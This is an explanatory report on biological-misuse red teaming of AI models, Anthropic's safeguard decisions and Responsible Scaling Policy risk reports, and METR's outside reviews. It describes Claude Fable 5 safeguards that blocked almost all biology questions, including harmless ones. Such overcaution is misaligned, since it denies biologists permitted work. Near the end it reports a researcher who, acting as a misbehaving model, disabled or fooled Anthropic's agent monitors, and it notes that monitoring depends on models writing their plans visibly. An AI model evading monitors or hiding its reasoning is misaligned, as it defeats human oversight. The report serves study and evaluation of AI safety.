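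Scientists remain divided over a ban, and no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. One difficulty is deciding which work to ban. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, could help produce mirror drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Researchers discussed such questions at a conference in Paris in June 2025.

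A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that the government will not fund. It does not mention ribosomes or other intermediate steps. A researcher who wants federal money to build a mirror ribosome must therefore judge, before anyone else reviews the proposal, whether the work has a "substantial risk" of leading to a mirror organism.

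## Red teaming for biological misuse and Anthropic's safeguards decision of May 2025

Unlike a biosafety committee, which knows who will do an experiment and in which laboratory, a company that releases an AI model doesn't know who will use it or where. Before release, it therefore has people test how much the model would help someone who wanted to cause harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of biological misuse was low, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous.

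### How a red-team exercise is organised

Anthropic starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, what they would try to do and what makes it difficult now. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model that could significantly help them obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds and need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic does not publish the detailed scenarios because they might encourage someone to try.

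The choice of testers depends on the threat model. Specialists can recognise a dangerous answer, but finding out what novices could do with it requires testing novices. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte and recruited outside participants for a trial.

Testers who have only the public version of a model may spend most of their time dealing with refusals. Anthropic therefore also gave the specialists a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Testing it shows roughly what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards. The company also tested versions saved at different points in training and gave their scores to its decision-makers.

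A company should decide before testing which results would worry it. Anthropic set numerical limits for most of its tests, but for the specialists' work it asked for a written judgement on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes how the company used the results to make its decision. The Frontier Red Team wrote a report, and a separate internal team wrote a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, received both documents and made the decision. This is a structured review with named decision-makers, although all of them work for a company that benefits from releasing the model.

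### What different tests can establish

| Test | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | That a model can give a particular kind of dangerous help | Can't show how much a novice would gain from it |
| Automated question sets | How a model compares with experts and other models on the same questions | Leave out practical skill, and strong models soon pass them |
| Controlled trials with novices | How much access to a model changes what people achieve | Slow, expensive and often too small |

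Experts can follow up a suspicious answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But finding no dangerous answer is weak evidence that the model can't give one. If a model gave such an answer in one conversation out of 1,000, testers who held 200 conversations would miss it 82% of the time.

Question sets are easy to repeat, so they are good for tracking progress, but they are less useful once every model passes. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 safeguards, already scored higher than that. Passing the test therefore did little to help Anthropic decide whether Claude Opus 4 was different.

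A controlled trial is the only one of these methods that measures what people would have achieved without the model.

### The results for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 alongside a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | Limits set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to people with only the internet | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
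| First virology task, five attempts | Reassuring below 50%, worrying above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task, five attempts | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Worrying from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

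The result for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was reasonable because the groups were small. If the internet group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 3.15. The upper limit was less sensible, because with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it could not have been reached either.

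The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists spent three days probing Opus 4 and reported that it posed substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers thought it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But on the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic gave this result little weight because the human graders' scores were unreliable.

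Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker standard. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers and block those that could help with biological weapons. The company also offered rewards to outsiders who reported ways around the classifiers, let vetted users apply for exemptions, and made the model harder to steal. It called the decision provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to the weaker standard if further testing showed that the model did not need ASL-3.

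Anthropic did not make this decision solely because of the tests on Opus 4. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which had improved somewhat on weapons-related tasks, the company had already decided to give its next flagship model stronger safeguards whether or not they proved necessary. The new tests probably mattered more for Sonnet 4, because they gave the company a reason to release it without those safeguards.

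### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a real laboratory because a good written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in summer 2025, without their safety classifiers.

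Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and received no teaching in how to do them. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
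|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. These numbers are so small that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

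The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the data and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

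The models' high scores on biology tests did not lead to a similar advantage in the laboratory. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions and know what to ask, while a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect details for one of the core tasks. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone work may teach manual skills better than reading instructions.

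The trial may understate the danger from newer models or more skilled users. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Forecasts of the risk

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

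Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

If the specialists' conditional forecasts were right, the annual risk had already risen fivefold. But people who misjudged how soon AI would pass a test may also have misjudged how much passing it would matter. A second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives some reason to think so. In it, 77 people forecast the results of the laboratory trial before they were known.

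| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how well novices would do using it in a laboratory. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, much like the cancer researchers who overestimated how many experiments would replicate. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

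Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest kept them the same. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was sensible because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Before the result, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their estimates moved closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the result and each other's forecasts, but this doesn't show that the new estimates were more accurate.

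The institute's first study also asked about safeguards. The median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to defeat and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would save at least 850 lives a year on average, which could justify considerable expense even though an epidemic would remain unlikely.

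### What to do when the evidence is unclear

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, discussed the ASL-3 decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026). More than nine months after the decision, and after much further work, including a randomised trial, he wrote that "we still lack compelling evidence" that the risk was high. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, and expects AI companies to spend a long time in it.

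A company in this position can still work out how likely it must be that the model is dangerous for each measure to be worthwhile. Suppose safeguards would cost 1% as much as the loss they would prevent if the model is dangerous. They are worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. A pause in development that prevented the same loss but cost 50% as much as that loss would be worthwhile only if the chance exceeded 50%. If the company thinks the chance is around 10%, it should add the safeguards and continue development, even though it has no compelling evidence of danger.

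The same reasoning shows why the laboratory trial was not a good reason to remove the safeguards. Suppose a company starts with a 10% chance that AI doubles a novice's odds of success, and otherwise expects no effect. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time when there was no effect. After a negative result, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

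This is well above the 1% at which safeguards become worthwhile. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. If that were the feared effect, the figure would be about 3%.

A decision rule for the grey zone should therefore require safeguards with a manageable burden until the company can show that the risk is below the break-even point, and reserve very burdensome measures for stronger evidence. It should also state in advance what evidence would be enough to remove the safeguards and set a date for reviewing that evidence, because a provisional measure can otherwise become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Karnofsky also opposes committing a company to pause unilaterally in the grey zone, partly because he thinks this puts pressure on its staff to judge models safe.

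A safeguard that stops most biologists from using a model needs a much higher chance of danger to justify it than one that stops only a few. Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. In August 2026 it reduced the blocks by about 85% but continued to bar riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

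Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's safeguards much harder to defeat by giving many departments a shared goal. However, he is "pretty uncertain" whether this goal deserved so much effort.

### The judgements of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's closest decisions were about the more serious danger of models helping to create new chemical and biological weapons. Its policy now has a threshold for this, CB-2, above the CB-1 threshold for help in making known ones. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is a stronger conclusion than it had reached about Claude Opus 4.

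The company reached the same verdict on two models in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model.

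The threshold had also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the policy once described a model that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording may well describe the danger more precisely, but it also sounds harder to meet, and the company made the change as its models were getting close to the threshold. Criteria set in advance offer less protection if the organisation they bind can rewrite them between decisions.

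In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. It had asked teams to work on two demanding scenarios with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. These are estimates of what would have happened without AI, and METR's software developers were badly wrong when they made such estimates about their own work. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

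Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new AI models, agreed with the decision. But he asked what score would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump before it happened. He had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing an earlier model was right but that Anthropic's evaluation process "is breaking down".

His concern about a jump is plausible because a complicated project can depend on its weakest step. Suppose a team using AI has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four steps of a project but only a 5% chance of completing the fifth and last. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a new model raises the last figure to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%, while the average score across the steps rises only from 73% to 90%. An evaluator who watched only the average would see steady progress. Testing each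 step separately would show which step was keeping the risk down, but the evaluator would still have to guess when a model would overcome it.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This makes the threat model harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much the scientists gained from Claude or whether they intended to make a weapon.

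### Criticisms of red teaming and examples of its effects

AI companies have no common standard for biological red teaming. Each decides whom to hire, how long they get and what result is worrying. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, has its own category of "High" biological and chemical capability, which the company applied to ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic's ASL-3 decision (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, 2025). Readers can't tell from the two companies' labels which product was more dangerous. Shared tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test make comparison easier, but companies can still draw different conclusions from the same score.

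Outside testers also tend to get little time. Deloitte had three days with Opus 4. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, to assess its ability to do AI research rather than its biological risks. METR was unpaid, which gave it some independence, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. The same arrangement applied when METR assessed Mythos 5.2.

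Tests before release can't show how safeguards will behave later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of released models with 542 biology prompts, some harmless and some hazardous. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. This change made the model more useful to biologists, but a change that let through more hazardous requests could go unnoticed without regular testing.

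It is often unclear whether red teaming affects a release, as with Opus 4, but there is better evidence that it changes the product. OpenAI used its experts' work on GPT-4 to collect training data that made the model better at refusing requests about dangerous chemicals. Before the release of Opus 4, outsiders and other red-teamers found a small number of ways to get past Anthropic's new classifiers, and the company identified fixes. It could test a fix by repeating the attack, but it can't test a decision to release a model that way.

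## Anthropic's risk reports, staff survey and outside review

Anthropic can check a release decision only by examining the evidence and reasoning behind it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes how it does this. Since February 2026 the policy has centred on risk reports, in which the company argues, with evidence, how much danger its models pose. METR reviewed part of the first report and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees, too weak to establish it.

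### Who writes, reviews and decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's subject experts | Assess the risks and write the report |
| Other staff, and usually some outside experts | Look for weaknesses in the evidence and reasoning |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the report and decide whether development and release go ahead |
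| Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism afterwards |
| External reviewers, in some cases | Publish their own assessment |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that appoints directors to Anthropic's board. The board and the Trust do not normally have to approve a risk report, but they must if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release.

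In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide on releases, also propose changes to the policy that governs those decisions. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic no longer has to let outsiders check a finding that a model is below this threshold, unless the Trust asks.

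Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may publish anything that is not confidential. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic decided some of the evidence was too sensitive to share so widely. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

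The internal review has also become less formal. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for "separate internal reviewers". The current version requires thorough internal feedback but does not require that it come from people who did not write the report.

### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to have certain safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

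| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fixed thresholds, each with required safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A written case that a model is below a threshold replaces tests chosen in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk reports and a roadmap replace most of the conditional promises |
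| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of a doubling in the pace of AI progress |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers for the Trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research, and fewer staff see complete reports |

Anthropic had begun to loosen the fixed rules well before 2026. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the tests chosen in advance because the company's best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a few small breaches from the first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

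In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the thresholds did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report, for example, describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

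The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which the company grades itself. By April it had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how data retention affects safeguards. Neither is evidence that risk fell, since starting a research project is much easier than getting useful results from it. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

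Anthropic still makes a few conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay development if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether these conditions apply.

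### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for automated AI research determines whether external review is required and whether the promises to delay can apply. Anthropic now would consider the threshold crossed if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress had become twice as fast, probably because AI was doing the research.

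Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one year. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace would then bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year instead of two. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on things such as the supply of chips.

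Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. The July revision settled how to treat a case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI doubled it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue.

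### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In one section, Anthropic argued that these models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research was likely to be automated before other dangerous fields.

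Models had already passed most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a direct replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

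Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five again and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Its report said that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question.

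An answer of "under 50%" cannot show that a risk is very low, because someone who believes the chance is 0.1% and someone who believes it is 49% must choose the same option. Suppose a model able to replace entry-level researchers would lead to a catastrophe 2% of the time. The two beliefs then imply risks of about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100. Even a thousand answers of "under 50%" would not narrow that range.

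The first round of answers was less reassuring than the final count. If the five other answers meant a chance of at least 50%, the group's average was at least 16%, even if the remaining eleven people put the chance at zero.

The follow-up could also have biased the result. METR points out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

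Even a friendly follow-up distorts the count if it includes only people who gave worrying answers. Suppose eight of the 16 think the chance is above 50% and eight think it is below. Two people in each group misread the question and choose the wrong answer. The errors cancel out, so the survey still correctly shows eight against eight. If the company then contacts only the eight who gave the higher answer, it corrects two errors and finds six against ten, because the two people who gave the lower answer by mistake are not asked again. Contacting everyone, or a random selection, would avoid this.

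The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic called the survey the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants that it was a main input to ruling in or out ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers the lack of lower answers a significant problem, and the wording, the follow-up and the small sample minor ones. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers expected the model to reach the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

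METR also doubts that people can answer such questions accurately, because the developers in its own trial had misjudged how AI affected their work. It is especially sceptical of forecasts about what a model could do with better tools when the participants had not used the model for long.

METR recommends an option such as "under 1%" or letting people give any percentage. It also recommends more participants, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. Asking for percentages would have taken almost no effort, much less than GSK's experts need to draw a whole probability curve. Percentages would also have let Anthropic score the forecasts after three months, if it had decided in advance how to tell whether the model could do the job.

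### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR found a gap in the argument, because a model that can't fully automate research could still make it dangerously fast. For example, AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. If those tasks used to take 80% of a project's time and AI made them almost instantaneous, the project would take a fifth as long. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted evidence for this.

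Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests of the model. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately supplied some useful evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

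The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, and it would not have it for a model used only internally. To decide on either release or internal use, the company needs evidence that is convincing before any public use.

The review took 52 days:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic gives METR a confidential supplement, and the review begins |
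| 25 March | METR sends a list of its disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft |
| 27 April | METR sends two finished versions |

By the end of its review, METR had to note that its conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. An outside review that takes two months can improve the next risk report, but it is too slow to inform most decisions about individual models.

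One of the two versions assessed the risk report as it stood. The other assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections, disclosing that one participant had never directly answered the question and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements participants had to imagine. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR recommends reading the original version, which lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem.

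Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's publication of either version. Their confidentiality agreement also let Anthropic remove sensitive information, but it removed nothing. Anthropic had allowed METR to tell the public about the review while it was under way, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. But a reviewer that knows the company can veto publication may still soften its criticism. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of confidential material.

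### Cooperation and pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes the old policy got departments to cooperate. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many parts of the company had to help before its classifiers could reliably block dangerous requests. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities or their own opinions about what was dangerous.

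The public goal gave the departments a reason to do the work, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly to coordinate it. The people running Google's forecasting market had neither advantage when they tried to win over supply chain managers.

The effect on security was mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky considers that limit a good bet, but worries that the company neglected more ordinary security work. Employees also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required the company to stop a technically skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing a model.

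The next thresholds were a bigger problem. Many people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed them, which Anthropic's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He writes that this prospect put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

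This is a plausible account of how a strict rule can lead people to report evidence less honestly. Drug companies had a similar problem when they rewarded teams for advancing weak drugs. Anthropic's decisions partly support the account. In May 2025, when the required safeguards were manageable, it adopted ASL-3 without proof that Claude Opus 4 needed it. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 survey under the old policy, and the survey's flaws mostly favoured a reassuring answer, but nothing shows that pressure from the policy caused them. Karnofsky is also defending a change that he had promoted for about a year.

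Critics reply that a threshold no longer constrains the company if crossing it has no serious consequences. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. Anthropic may now be more willing to admit that a model is dangerous, but it has promised less about how it will respond.

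Both arguments can be right, and which policy is safer depends on how the company behaves. Suppose that under the strict policy, staff recognise a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the company always stops when they do. Under the flexible policy, they recognise it 90% of the time. If the company then stops in only a fifth of those cases, it stops 18% of dangerous models, compared with 30% under the strict policy. If it stops in half of them, it stops 45%. The risk reports would be better in both cases, so better reports alone don't show that the flexible policy is safer.

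Karnofsky answers that the old promises were never as binding as people thought, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The company could always revise its policy, and it had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He also thinks a pause by one company would probably achieve little while others continued. He adds that staff may follow a rule's wording and ignore its purpose when they consider the rule unreasonable.

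Another way to reduce the pressure is to let people with no stake in the answer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The consequences of crossing it could then stay in place. Anthropic's policy goes only partway towards this, because external reviewers comment on the company's finding but do not make it. Reviewers would also need enough time and access to do better than the company's own staff.

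### METR's other reviews

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and promote it to AI companies, so METR is not a complete outsider to this system. METR has since examined Anthropic's reasoning several times, with different levels of access.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, again in two versions because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis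 in some places.

These reviews mostly assess evidence that the company has chosen and supplied. A red team can find what that evidence leaves out. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

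The researcher could plan in private, which makes the result less alarming. If Anthropic had monitored the researcher's notes, as it monitors much of its models' written reasoning, it would have discovered the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thinks that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write their plans where monitors can read them.

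METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger of AI agents operating without permission inside these companies. A reviewer that assesses several companies can compare their practices, which Anthropic cannot easily do from its own records.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the situation up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to use it only internally, so METR would not have months of public use to rely on.

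The report also disclosed a serious failure, in which contractor chats ran without bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says this lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The February risk report came out during that period, and METR did not review its sections on biological weapons. Checking the reasoning in those sections might not have revealed that the filters were off, because someone would have had to test whether they were running.

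In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to. But he notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so it is hard to tell whether the higher rating reflects a large or small change in risk. Without numbers, nobody can later score the ratings. The Trust had not used its new power to request an external review, and he thinks it should do so next time.

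The evidence on automated research had become broader. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still asked staff about replacing junior employees, and a substantial number of engineers now thought this might be possible within several months. It is not clear whether the company adopted METR's advice on the survey's wording and answer options. Anthropic also used an index of progress across many tests, and CoBench, which measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose.

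| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level at which Anthropic thinks a model might replace its research staff | 85% |

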